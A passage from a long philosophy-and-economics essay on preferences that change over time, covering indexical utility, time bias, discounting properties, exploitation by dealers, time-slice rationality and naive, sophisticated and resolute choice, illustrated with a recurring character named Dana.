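A single formula produces the whole table, and Dana can use it on any day. But each row is a separate ranking of the two histories, made on the date in the first column. The repaired model is therefore a time-indexed model with a rule for producing the ranking at each date. The rule is time-invariant because it refers to the present instead of a fixed date, but it doesn't give Dana one ranking of histories that holds at every date.

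The repair adds to a list of separate rankings by also comparing entries in different rows. In history 2, being at Wednesday evening (0) is better than being at Monday (−1). This comparison makes sense to Dana, because if she woke up knowing she was in history 2 but not what day it was, she would hope it was Wednesday evening. She can't choose what day it is, but finding out could be good or bad news.

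Knowing which day she would be glad to wake up on doesn't help her decide whether to go to the gym. On Friday evening she knows what day it is, and she still has to choose between acting on what she wants now and acting on what she wanted on Monday.

### Not knowing what time it is

Spohn (2024), in *Indexical utility*, gives a mathematical account of preferences like these. An indexical expression, such as "I", "now" or "tomorrow", refers to different things depending on who uses it and when. Spohn distinguishes the utility of "I get $100 in a week" from the utility of "I get $100 on 8 November". On 1 November the two utilities are equal, say 10. On 2 November, $100 in a week is still worth 10, but $100 on 8 November is now six days away and may be worth 11. According to Spohn, economists who write about time preference assume that indexical utilities stay constant, so the utility of getting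 money on a fixed date can change simply because time passes.

Beliefs can be indexical too. Spohn borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry, who wants to attend a committee meeting at noon but doesn't get up from his desk until he realises that it is noon now. A timeless ranking of histories can handle this case, because Perry always prefers histories in which he attends the meeting, and only his belief about the time changes. Dana's case is harder because she reverses her ranking of the histories when she realises that it is Wednesday.

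Spohn connects the two kinds of utility through the agent's beliefs about what time it is. If v is the utility of something happening on a fixed date t, and u is the utility of its happening τ days from now, then

v(A on date t) = the sum over τ of P(date t is τ days from now) × u(A in τ days).

A negative τ stands for something in the past. The same formula works with hours instead of days. Suppose Dana knows that her one-hour operation is on Wednesday afternoon, but she wakes up unsure whether it is Wednesday morning or evening. She assigns −1 to an hour of pain ahead of her and 0 to an hour of pain behind her. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that it is still morning, the operation has a utility of 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 = −0.6. If she then sees from a clock that it is nine in the morning, the operation's utility falls to −1, even though she feels the same as before about past and future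 pain.

The formula assumes that being at a particular time has no value of its own, and that learning what happens on a fixed date doesn't tell the agent what time it is now. Spohn thinks both assumptions are reasonable for the consumption choices economists study. With a further assumption about the discount rate, he uses the formula to argue that people should discount the future at a constant rate. He is unsure how much this adds to older arguments, because people rarely make economic plans without knowing the date.

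Spohn says that neither utility tied to dates nor utility tied to the present moment is always more basic. Someone who wants to hand in her tax return by a fixed date works out from the calendar how soon she has to do it. When she wants her medicine within reach from now on, the relevant dates follow from that wish. A timeless ranking of histories suits the tax return well, but to cover the medicine too, it would have to represent her concern about "from now on" as if it came from a concern about particular dates.

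### "Me" as well as "now"

The word "me" raises a similar problem, because it refers to a different person depending on who says it. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai considers three designs for a selfish agent. The first cares about its own perceptions, as AIXI cares about the rewards it receives. The second has a fixed utility function over the world, and that function includes a description detailed enough to identify the agent. The third starts by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

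A timeless ranking of histories can be selfish if it has a built-in description of the agent who holds it. It could favor histories in which a woman with certain identifying details, such as her birthplace and fingerprints, has a pleasant life. If Dana has this ranking and fits the description, she will look after herself. But Wei Dai points out that people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains, so human selfishness can't begin this way.

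A commenter suggested that a brain could point to its owner without describing her. A computer's memory may contain an instruction to read the file at a certain position on its disk. The instruction leads to the same file if someone moves the computer, but to a different file if someone copies the instruction to another computer. Similarly, Dana and her sister could both have brains that favor "the person this brain belongs to". They would have the same rule but rank histories differently, because the ranking depends on whose brain the rule is in.

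Wei Dai's copying example shows how this can reverse an agent's preference. Suppose an egoist that cares about its own perceptions is about to be copied. One copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the two units, but afterwards the copy cares only about its own pleasure and takes the one. The possible histories are the same, but "me" now refers to only one of the copies. Wei Dai concludes that the egoist would want to change itself into some other kind of agent before the copying.

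The agent that narrows its concern as it observes things also has a reason to change itself, because, like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, it can serve its present values best by making them permanent. Wei Dai thinks a person might instead decide that her observations should never have changed whom she cares about, and try to return to her earlier values. If she returned to the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. Wei Dai doesn't know whether people should make their current values permanent, restore earlier ones or leave their values alone.

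### Is it irrational to prefer past pain?

If it is a mistake to care whether pain is past or future, the timeless model could still describe what rational people prefer. *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski 2025) examines an argument that caring about the timing of an experience for its own sake is always irrational. Its premises are that a rational person's preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences, meaning differences that give her no reason to prefer one thing to another, and that a difference in when a pain happens is arbitrary.

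Podgorski first applies the argument to a character called Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday. He is also relieved to learn that a painful childhood accident, which he had forgotten, happened on a Tuesday. His preferences seem absurd, but they don't depend on what day it is now, so a timeless model can represent them by counting an hour of pain on a Monday as, say, twenty hours on any other day. Such a model can't represent Dana's hope on Wednesday morning, which most people would find natural. A preference can therefore fit the timeless model without being reasonable.

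Parfit discussed a similar character and thought such preferences were clearly irrational, because they depend only on when the pain occurs and draw an arbitrary line. Podgorski replies that it often seems reasonable to care about more than how a pain feels. A mother cares more about her own child's pain than about a stranger's, even if the two pains feel the same. Someone who defends Dana could add that the line between past and future is less arbitrary than the line between Monday and Tuesday, because she still has to go through future pain. But a critic could answer that this only repeats that the pain is in the future.

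Another reply draws on David Hume, who held that no basic desire is contrary to reason, not even a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratched finger. People who agree with him can still criticise desires that conflict with each other or rest on false beliefs. On this view, someone who prefers apples to oranges for no reason isn't making a mistake, but someone whose preferences are circular may be. The argument from arbitrariness therefore works only if rationality requires good reasons for our preferences as well as consistency among them. Podgorski suggests that the case against every kind of time bias may depend on whether we can explain what is wrong with Garfield.

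Thomas Nagel tried to base neutrality about time on the fact that the same person lives every part of a life. As Adrian Piper explains in *Nagel's Internalism*, Nagel thought that someone who recognised only the reasons she has now would be cut off from the rest of her life, with no reason to prepare for the future or to regret ignoring it. He argued that any judgment about what she has reason to do now implies a tenseless judgment, which she could accept at any time. Piper objects that people can change their minds about very important things without becoming someone else, so Dana's later interests needn't be her interests now. Even if Dana agrees on Wednesday that Tuesday's pain was hers and gave her a reason to avoid it, it doesn't follow that she should mind it as much as future pain.

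In 2011, the philosopher Tom Dougherty argued that Dana's bias can make her worse off for certain if she is also cautious, meaning she will accept slightly more pain on average to avoid a much worse outcome. His argument doesn't depend on whether she has good reasons for the bias. In a version of his example, a coin toss determines her treatment. If it lands heads, she has four hours of surgery on Tuesday and one on Thursday. If it lands tails, she has three hours on Thursday only. She doesn't learn how the coin landed, and a drug makes her forget Tuesday.

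On Monday, she has five hours of pain ahead if the coin landed heads and three if it landed tails. A doctor offers her a pill that will shorten Thursday's surgery by 29 minutes if the coin landed heads and lengthen it by 30 if it landed tails. She takes it, because it makes the worse outcome better. By Wednesday, Tuesday's pain no longer matters to her, so tails is now the worse outcome. The doctor offers a second pill with heads and tails reversed, and she takes that too. However the coin landed, she has one more minute of pain than if she had refused both pills.

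Planning ahead doesn't necessarily stop her from taking both pills. On Monday she may know that she will take the second pill whatever she does now. If she refuses the first pill, her total pain will be 5 hours 30 minutes on heads and 2 hours 31 minutes on tails. If she takes it, the totals will be 5 hours 1 minute and 3 hours 1 minute. Because she is cautious, she may well prefer the second pair of totals and take both pills, knowing that together they will add a minute to her pain.

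The argument counts against Dana's bias only if she is also cautious. If she cared only about her average amount of future pain, she would refuse both pills, since each adds half a minute on average. Someone who thinks the bias is reasonable could therefore blame the caution instead. Dana could also keep both attitudes and avoid the loss if she could commit on Monday to refusing the second pill. But on Wednesday, when she no longer minds what happened on Tuesday, she would want to break that commitment.

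## When rankings held at different dates agree, and what disagreement costs

Dana's two pills left her with an extra minute of pain because her ranking on Monday disagreed with her ranking on Wednesday. Economists study the same kind of disagreement using dated sums of money, which are easier to compare than operations. They have worked out exactly when an agent's rankings at different dates agree. It is less clear what follows when the rankings disagree, because two people who merely want different things can suffer the same losses.

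### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Suppose a bank lets Dana choose between $100 and $110 a day later. Here are three versions of the choice that differ only in their dates.

- A: on day 0, she compares $100 on day 0 with $110 on day 1.
- B: on day 0, she compares $100 on day 10 with $110 on day 11.
- C: on day 10, she compares $100 on day 10 with $110 on day 11.

Halevy defines three properties, each of which requires two of these comparisons to come out the same way.

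- Stationarity links A and B. The date of evaluation stays at day 0, and both payments move ten days later.
- Time invariance links A and C. The payments and the date of evaluation all move ten days later, so every delay from the present stays the same.
- Time consistency links B and C. The payments stay on days 10 and 11, and only the date of evaluation moves.

The full definitions cover all amounts and dates. Write (x, s) for getting x dollars on date s, and ~ₜ for indifference on date t. For any amounts x and y, delays a and b, and dates t and t′, the comparisons become:

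- A: (x, t + a) ~ₜ (y, t + b)
- B: (x, t′ + a) ~ₜ (y, t′ + b)
- C: (x, t′ + a) ~ₜ′ (y, t′ + b)

Stationarity means that A is true exactly when B is. Time invariance means that A is true exactly when C is, and time consistency means that B is true exactly when C is. Halevy proves that any two of these properties imply the third. If A is true exactly when B is, and also exactly when C is, then B must be true exactly when C is. The same reasoning works for the other two pairs. (The definitions use indifference, but they carry over to strict preference if Dana always prefers more money to less and sooner to later.)

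### Four ways to discount

Suppose Dana values x dollars after a delay of D days at x/(1 + D), a simple form of hyperbolic discounting. On day 0, $100 on day 10 is worth 100/11 = 9.09 to her and $110 on day 11 is worth 110/12 = 9.17, so she prefers to wait for the $110. On day 1 both payments are worth exactly 10, and from day 2 onwards she prefers the $100. On day 10, the $100 is worth 100 to her and the $110 only 55.

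If she instead multiplies by 0.95 for each day of delay, her ranking never changes, because the later payment is always worth 4.5% more. On day 0 the $110 is worth 62.57 and the $100 is worth 59.87. On day 10 they are worth 104.50 and 100.

The table adds two more rules. Each gives Dana's value, on day τ, for x dollars on day t.

| Rule | A | B | C | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x × 0.95^(t − τ) | $110 | $110 | $110 | all three |
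| the same, but with 0.8 in place of 0.95 from day 10 | $110 | $110 | $100 | stationarity only |
| x / (1 + t − τ) | $100 | $110 | $100 | time invariance only |
| x / (1 + t) | $100 | $110 | $110 | time consistency only |

Any two of the properties imply the third, so nobody can have exactly two. The table leaves out only people who have none of them, such as someone who discounts hyperbolically and whose impatience also changes with age. *Weighted Temporal Utility* (Gerber and Rohde, 2013) gives a formula for each of the five cases, and Halevy's experiment found people who fit each one.

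In the third row, Dana uses the same formula every day, but it doesn't give her a single timeless ranking of dated payments. Her rule about past and future pain likewise didn't give her a timeless ranking of histories.

Time consistency is much closer to what is required for the timeless model, since one ranking can replace many if they all agree. But the agreement may cover only future outcomes. Gerber and Rohde's definition applies only to dates of evaluation no later than either outcome. Dana could discount future pain at a constant rate, satisfy this definition, and still hope on Wednesday that she had the ten-hour operation on Tuesday.

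The second row describes someone who discounts at a constant rate on any given day, but at a different constant rate later. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) gives the example of a young person who expects, from watching her elders, to discount differently in middle age. Her ranking on any one day looks consistent, so someone who questioned her only once would not suspect that it conflicts with her rankings on other days.

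*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) suggests the rule in the last row as a repair for an AI system that discounts hyperbolically and can rewrite itself. The system would count delays from the date of the rewrite instead of from the present. On day 10 it would still weight days 10 and 11 by 1/11 and 1/12, as it did on day 0, so it would keep to its plans. It must therefore know how much time has passed since the rewrite. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine two copies of the system, one of which travels to another solar system at high speed. Less time passes for the traveller, so the copies may want different things when it returns. An agent that stayed at home could have the same problem if it lost count of the days.

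### Different answers on the same day

Questionnaires about patience usually cover only how people rank options now, because asking how they rank them later means finding the same people again. Ok and Masatlioglu (2003), in *A General Theory of Time Preferences*, describe the usual result. Most people prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in a year and a day to $100 in a year.

A person who discounts at a constant rate could not answer like this, however she values money. If she prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, then u(100) is greater than δ × u(110), where u is the value of an amount and δ is the daily discount factor. Multiplying both sides by δ³⁶⁵ gives the comparison a year away, and the left side is still greater, so she must also prefer $100 in 365 days to $110 in 366 days.

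The answers show that people's rankings aren't stationary, but like the choices between one apple and two, they don't show that anyone will change her mind. As *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* stresses, concluding that she will also requires time invariance. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point with the example of a wish to have wine on day 10. The wish can violate stationarity without the person disagreeing with her future self about whether wine on that day would be good. Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity.

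Ok and Masatlioglu also question whether people have a ranking of dated payments even on a single day. Someone might prefer $200 next week to $100 today, and $250 in two weeks to $200 next week, yet prefer $100 today to $250 in two weeks. This person thinks each one-week wait is worth the extra money, but that two weeks is too long to wait for an extra $150. These preferences form a cycle, so a time-indexed model with one ranking per date can't represent them either.

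### Why a constant rate is special

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when someone who keeps reconsidering her plan will continue to follow it. His agent has a fixed stock of something to consume, knows everything that will happen, and weights each date by how far away it is.

Suppose Dana has 110 chocolates to eat over three days, and weights today, tomorrow and the day after at 1, ½ and ⅓. If her pleasure each day grows with the logarithm of what she eats, the best plan divides the chocolates in proportion to the weights, so she plans to eat 60, 30 and 20. The next day she has 50 left, and the remaining two days now have weights of 1 and ½. Although she has learned nothing new, her best plan is now to eat about 33 and leave 17, instead of 30 and 20.

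With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, this doesn't happen. If she starts with 70 chocolates, she plans to eat 40, 20 and 10. The next day she divides the remaining 30 in the ratio 1 to ½, which gives 20 and 10 again.

Strotz shows that only weights of this second kind keep every plan intact. Write λ(D) for the weight of a date D years away, with λ(0) = 1. Someone deciding in 1956 how to divide her consumption between 1957 and 1958 compares λ(1) with λ(2). When she reconsiders in 1957, she compares λ(0) with λ(1). To divide what remains in the same way, she needs λ(2)/λ(1) to equal λ(1)/λ(0). The same argument applies to every pair of neighbouring years, so each extra year of delay must multiply the weight by the same number, k. Therefore λ(D) = kᴰ, which is discounting at a constant rate. (If k is 1, she doesn't discount at all.)

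This restricts only the weight that comes from a date's distance from the present. Strotz might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason is as good in March as in August. He can value calendar dates as differently as he likes without disrupting his plans.

According to *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, Strotz's result led economists to see constant-rate discounting as the only rational way to discount. Paul Samuelson, who proposed the standard model in 1937, and Frank Ramsey before him had both refused to treat it as a guide to how people should choose. Strotz saw nothing obviously irrational in a person whose plans keep changing, provided she takes those changes into account when she plans. He suspected that most people are born giving extra weight to the near future, and that parents and social pressure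 train them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate.

### Weights that change with the date

Strotz assumed that the agent uses the same weights by delay at every date. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, drop this assumption and let the agent have a new list of weights at each date, since people may become less short-sighted as they get older. Let dᵏₜ be the weight that the agent gives, on date k, to a reward on date t. They prove that the agent is time consistent in every possible environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

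dᵏₜ = αₖ × d¹ₜ for every date t from k onwards.

For the rankings to agree, each later list has to be what is left of the first list, with every weight multiplied by the same number. Multiplying all the weights by 5, for example, multiplies every option's value by 5 and doesn't change which is best.

The constant-rate Dana meets this condition. On day 0 she weights days 10 and 11 at 0.599 and 0.569, and on day 10 she weights them at 1 and 0.95, so both weights grow by a factor of 1.67. The hyperbolic Dana's weights grow by different factors. Her weight on day 10 rises elevenfold, from 1/11 to 1, and her weight on day 11 rises sixfold, from 1/12 to 1/2.

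Whenever the condition fails, the rankings disagree about some choice. For the hyperbolic Dana, a reward on day 11 counts 92% as much as the same reward on day 10 when she judges from day 0, but only 50% as much when she judges from day 10. If the earlier reward is between 50% and 92% of the later one, she will prefer on day 0 to wait for the later reward, then refuse to wait when day 10 comes. The bank's offer falls just inside this range, since $100 is 91% of $110.

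Strotz's result follows from this theorem. If weights depend only on delay, tomorrow's list is today's list shifted by one day. Tomorrow's list is then a multiple of what remains of today's list only if each weight is the same fraction of the one before.

The theorem puts almost no limit on the first list. Dana could count every day equally until she turns 80 and ignore everything afterwards, and her plans would never change. Garfield, who especially dreads Mondays, can also be time consistent.

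### Losing without an opponent

An inconsistent agent can do badly even if nobody tries to exploit it. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can claim a reward whenever it likes, but only once. The reward is ½ at the first step, ⅔ at the second, ¾ at the third, and so on. The agent cares only about the present step and the next one, and weights them equally. At the first step it prefers ⅔ next time to ½ now, so it waits. At the second step it prefers ¾ next time to ⅔ now, so it waits again. It keeps waiting for the same reason at every later step, and never collects the reward.

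At the first step, an agent that discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step of delay values the first four at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so it plans to claim the third. When it reaches the third step, claiming that reward is worth 0.75 and waiting for the fourth is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it carries out its plan.

Many game-playing programs look a fixed number of moves ahead, which makes them inconsistent in this way. Lattimore and Hutter say that this rarely hurts the programs' play, probably because few games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting. They also prove that an agent's loss, judged by its first list of weights, can't be much larger than the total amount by which its lists differ from one another. So an agent that discounts at a constant rate but makes tiny rounding errors won't end up postponing everything.

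An agent can be inconsistent even if each of its parts is consistent. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that adds up the values of work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a daily discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value today |
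|---|---|
| play every day | 1.00 |
| work every day | 3.00 |
| play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the table is the same, so the agent plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

This agent resembles the committee that chose pizzas. Each of its two members discounts at a constant rate and never changes its mind, but their sum doesn't discount at a constant rate. Play matters much less than work at long delays but catches up as the date gets closer. To follow its original plan, the agent would have to remember that it has already had its day off and give play less weight from then on. Pitis proves that when members' discount rates differ, every method of combining their preferences that satisfies a few plausible conditions needs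 this kind of memory.

### Selling Dana the same payment twice

Suppose a dealer knows how the hyperbolic Dana discounts. Dana is due $100 on day 10. On day 0, the dealer offers to replace it with $110 on day 11 for a fee of 5 cents. The later payment is worth $9.17 to her and the earlier one $9.09, a difference of nearly 8 cents, so she pays. On day 10, the dealer offers her the $100 back for a fee of $40. She would have $60 at once instead of a payment worth $55 to her, so she pays again. She now has her original $100 and has paid $40.05 in fees.

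A constant-rate discounter would have paid for the first swap and refused the second. Economists and philosophers often conclude that Dana is irrational, as they do with the stamp collector who pays for a series of trades and ends up with the original stamp.

Foresight protects her from this particular dealer. If she knows on day 0 that she will pay $40 to swap back, she can see that the first swap leads to $60 on day 10. That is worth only 5.45 to her, so she keeps the $100.

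Foresight becomes useless if the dealer instead offers two separate contracts. Under the early contract, which she can sign only on day 0, she pays 5 cents, gives up $100 on day 10 and gets $110 on day 11. Under the late contract, which she can sign only on day 10, she pays $40, gets $100 at once and gives up $110 on day 11. The late contract will be available whatever she does on day 0, and she will have enough money to honor either contract. Adding up the discounted payments gives these values.

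| What she signs | Value on day 0 | Value on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| the early contract only | 0.03 | −45 |
| the late contract only | −3.71 | 5 |
| both | −3.69 | −40 |

On day 0, signing the early contract makes her slightly better off whether or not she will sign the late one. On day 10, signing the late contract makes her better off by 5 whether or not she signed the early one. She therefore signs both, even though on each day she thinks signing neither would be better.

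### Two people who disagree

This table has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that story, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Most people don't conclude that either prisoner is irrational.

Dana can be compared to two sisters who share a bank account. Ava manages it on day 0 and values payments as Dana does that day. Beth manages it on day 10 and values payments as Dana does then. If each signs the contract she likes, the account loses $40.05. The dealer has profited from their disagreement, and the loss alone doesn't show that either sister made a mistake.

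Strotz had already compared a person over time to "an infinity of individuals". He also imagined a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate until he dies, when the next brother takes over. Miller and Yampolskiy add that inconsistency over time violates none of the usual economic conditions for rationality. Dana's preferences on any one day can be complete and transitive, and she can always choose what she likes best.

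A time-slice is a person as she is at one time. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden holds that the attitudes you should have at one time don't depend directly on the attitudes you have at other times. He also holds that you should treat your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

One of Hedden's arguments uses a machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and builds exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original woman. Hedden thinks we can work out from each duplicate's evidence what she should believe, without settling that question. If so, the rules of rational belief shouldn't mention personal identity. We can also ask whether the rules of rational preference should mention it. Suppose the original wanted to wait for the $110 and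 the duplicate in Los Angeles wants the $100. It would be odd if we had to solve the problem of personal identity before we could say whether the duplicate was irrational.

Hedden's paper deals only with beliefs, and its examples of exploitation involve bets. In one, someone now thinks that if it rained, the match was 75% likely to have been cancelled, but if she learns that it rained, she will put the chance at 65%. A bookmaker can offer her bets at the two times that each look fair when she accepts them but together lose her $5 whatever happens. Hedden replies that her earlier and later selves are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so calling the loss irrational assumes that a person's selves at different times have to cooperate in a way that separate people don't. His later book extends the view to preferences. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, quotes Hedden's claim in the book that every requirement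 of rationality concerns a single time. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, uses Hedden's view to reject the idea that a rational agent's choices have to fit together over time.

Another objection to arguments from exploitation doesn't depend on dividing people into slices. Hedden reports that the philosopher David Christensen raised it in 1991 against using exploitative bets to defend rules about belief. Such arguments seem to show that you should always adopt now the beliefs you expect to have later. Suppose Dana knows that after three glasses of wine she will be sure she can drive safely. A bookmaker could profit from the difference between her sober and drunken opinions, but she would be foolish to remove it by becoming sure now. So the argument can't be sound as it stands.

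### What the comparison leaves out

Hedden agrees that people shouldn't change their minds at random. His character Fickle Frank, a physicist, adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. Hedden argues that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of beliefs. Frank's evidence stays the same all day, so most of his opinions that day must be mistaken, and we can explain what is wrong with him without a rule about how his opinions at different times should fit together.

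This explanation does not seem to cover preferences, because no evidence determines whether Dana should prefer the gym to the sofa, or how much she should discount a day's delay. Unless exactly one ranking is rational for a person in her position, she might reverse her preferences every hour and still be perfectly rational within each hour.

Hedden mentions another explanation, though he prefers the one from evidence. Perhaps at each moment you shouldn't plan, or be disposed, to abandon your present attitudes for no reason. If we apply this to preferences, we can criticise the hyperbolic Dana for her state on day 0 alone, because her formula already implies that she will reverse her ranking by day 2, and she can work this out. The criticism wouldn't apply to a woman who unexpectedly stopped liking the gym, and it wouldn't show that Dana's day-0 ranking is the one to keep.

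### Agents that last longer than a moment

Another reply is that Dana at a single moment isn't really an agent. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people act largely through partial plans. Suppose Dana decides in January to run a marathon in June. She leaves the training schedule, the shoes and the train ticket for later, and her decision is useful only if she treats it as settled when those questions come up. If she reconsidered the whole project every morning, she could hardly do anything that takes longer than a day.

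*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues along these lines that at least one requirement of rationality, to fill in the details of one's partial plans, spans different times. Suppose Dana never buys the shoes. On any given day, waiting until tomorrow would have been harmless, so her mistake is hard to place at any one moment and lies instead in the whole series of days.

*A Reply to the Synchronist* defends requirements on mental processes, such as reasoning, against Hedden's arguments. Dana got hungrier while scoring her options that afternoon and ended up with a ranking she had never held, which shows why someone might want such requirements. A defender of time-slices could answer that we object to this process only because it leaves her with a bad list at the end, so the basic requirement still concerns a single time.

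Thinking takes time, and this does count against very thin slices, because any part of Dana that we treat as a separate agent has to last long enough to compare some options and choose. But that may take only a few minutes, so Dana on day 0 and Dana on day 10 could still be two agents. To show that they are one, a critic of Hedden has to point to something that connects them, such as a plan she makes on day 0 and carries out on day 10.

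The two contracts involve no such plan. Dana loses $40.05 and regrets it by her own standards on both days, which gives her a good reason to coordinate with herself if she can. Ava and Beth have the same reason to coordinate, and we wouldn't call them irrational for lacking an agreement. Dana is better placed to make one, because she remembers what she decided and will be there to carry it out. If she could easily have prevented the loss and didn't bother, we can criticise her for how she handled the disagreement between her rankings. That criticism would be just as fair if neither ranking contained a mistake.

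Plans also require less agreement than the timeless model assumes. To run her marathon, Dana has to keep training on mornings when she would rather stay in bed, so her decision to train has to survive changes in what she feels like doing. She doesn't have to rank bed and running the same way every morning. After she finishes the race in June, she can lose all interest in running without spoiling anything she planned in January.

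## Whose preferences count when they are expected to change

Dana could plan her marathon without knowing whether in July she would still care about running. Her later preferences are harder to ignore when one of her options will predictably change them. A time-indexed model can list her current ranking and the ranking she would have after each option, but she also needs a choice rule to determine which ranking to act on.

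### The potential addict

In a 1976 paper on changing tastes, the economist Peter Hammond considered a potential addict. Suppose Dana is curious about an addictive drug. She can leave it alone or try it once, and if she tries it, she must then decide whether to stop. She knows that trying it will change how she ranks the outcomes.

| | Leave it alone | Try it and stop | Become addicted |
|---|---|---|---|
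| Dana before trying | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Dana after trying | – | 5 | 10 |

A naive chooser picks the plan she likes best now and assumes she will follow it. Dana tries the drug, meaning to stop. After trying it, she scores stopping at 5 and addiction at 10, so she keeps taking it and ends up with the outcome she originally ranked last.

A sophisticated chooser begins with the last decision and works backwards. Dana predicts that if she tries the drug she will keep taking it, so she expects trying it to lead to addiction, which she now values at 0. She values not trying it at 6, so she doesn't try it.

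A resolute chooser adopts the plan she likes best now and sticks to it. Following this rule, Dana tries the drug and stops, even though by then she would rather carry on. She gets 10 by her original ranking, more than under either of the other rules.

### What is wrong with each rule

Naive choice depends on a false prediction, so it is hard to recommend. But people can't avoid it when they don't foresee a change, and it sometimes does no harm. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which naive and sophisticated choice lead to the same consumption and a single unchanging utility function represents it.

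Dana's 110 chocolates are an example of this. With weights of 1, ½ and ⅓ on the three days, the naive Dana ate 60 on the first day, then changed her plan for the rest and ate about 33 and 17. A sophisticated Dana knows that tomorrow she will divide whatever is left in the ratio two to one. If she leaves R chocolates, they are worth (½ + ⅓) × log R to her today, plus a constant. She therefore does best to eat 110 / (1 + ⅚) = 60 today, and she eats the same amounts as the naive Dana on the other two days. Someone who gave the three dates fixed weights of 1, 5/9 and 5/18 would also eat these amounts, without ever changing her mind.

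With the drug, the two rules lead to different outcomes. Under sophisticated choice, Dana settles for 6 even though nothing outside her prevents her from getting 10. She predicts her later decision and plans around it, as she would with the weather.

Her choice is also only as good as her prediction. Suppose she thinks there is a chance p that she will carry on after trying the drug. Trying it is then worth 10 × (1 − p) to her, which is more than 6 whenever p is below 0.4. If she puts her risk of addiction at 30% when it is really 90%, she will try the drug even after working backwards.

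A sophisticated chooser can sometimes do better by changing her later options. Suppose Dana gives a friend a deposit that she will lose if she uses the drug a second time, and losing it would lower her score by 6 points. After trying the drug, she will score addiction at 10 − 6 = 4 and stopping at 5, so she will stop and keep the deposit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives the example of a retirement scheme that takes money from each pay cheque and charges a penalty for early withdrawal. Odysseus removed the option altogether by having his crew tie him to the mast, so he could hear the Sirens but not steer towards them.

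Resolute choice requires no deposit or rope, but Dana has to stop when she would rather carry on. If she overestimates her resolve, she ends up where the naive chooser does. Even if she has the willpower, it isn't obvious what reason she has to use it, since she would be following a ranking she no longer holds.

The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen answer that being rational means deliberating in the way that serves you best overall, and that people who keep to good plans do better than those who reconsider at every step. Their answer has an awkward consequence in a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you painfully ill for a day. You will have the money before it is time to drink the toxin, and you can keep it even if you don't drink.

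Someone who expects to reconsider in the afternoon can't sincerely intend to drink the toxin, so she gets nothing. A resolute chooser forms the intention, gets the million and then drinks the toxin. Gauthier and McClennen accept that drinking it is rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their view is not widely accepted, and some people find it completely counter-intuitive.

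Bratman also defends sticking to plans, but he thinks the planner should consider how she will see things when the plan is over. This works well for temptations that pass. If Dana's craving fades within a month, she will be glad she stopped. But if the drug has changed her tastes for good, a year later she will still rank addiction above stopping and regret having stopped. The two rows of scores don't show which will happen, so Bratman's test requires her ranking at a third date.

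Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that people need resolve as often as this debate suggests. Someone who takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web can go back to work at many different moments and still finish on time. She has to go back at some point, but she doesn't need to plan exactly when. Dana has less leeway, because she faces only one decision after trying the drug.

Spohn points out in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* that resolute choice also assumes that the earlier and later choosers are the same person. Ava couldn't resolve on day 0 that Beth would refuse the dealer's contract on day 10. Likewise, if Dana's selves at different times are separate agents, her earlier self can't bind her later self by making a resolution.

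### One model for two situations

Spohn thinks that sophisticated and resolute choice are each reasonable in some cases, and that the usual economic models leave out the information needed to tell those cases apart. These models describe a tree of decisions, with the agent's options, probabilities and utilities at each point, all of which can differ from one point to the next. Spohn finds this structure, or an equivalent one, in work from Strotz and Hammond to McClennen. He argues that it can't be enough, because the same tree can fit two situations that call for different strategies.

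In his simpler pair of examples, an agent values one option at 1 and another at 0, and will choose between them later. She can ensure her preference stays the same or leave it open, in which case it has an even chance of reversing.

Suppose that one evening, after the travel agency has closed, a beautifully made brochure leaves Dana longing for a €3,000 holiday. She can decide now to book it in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether she still wants the holiday. Many people would sleep on it, because they know how seductive such brochures are.

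Now suppose Dana is about to walk down a street where hawkers sell ornaments for €20, or for €5 after some haggling. She doesn't think the ornaments are worth even €5. She can ignore the hawkers, or listen and risk letting them talk her into buying something. Here it seems sensible to ignore them and protect her current preference.

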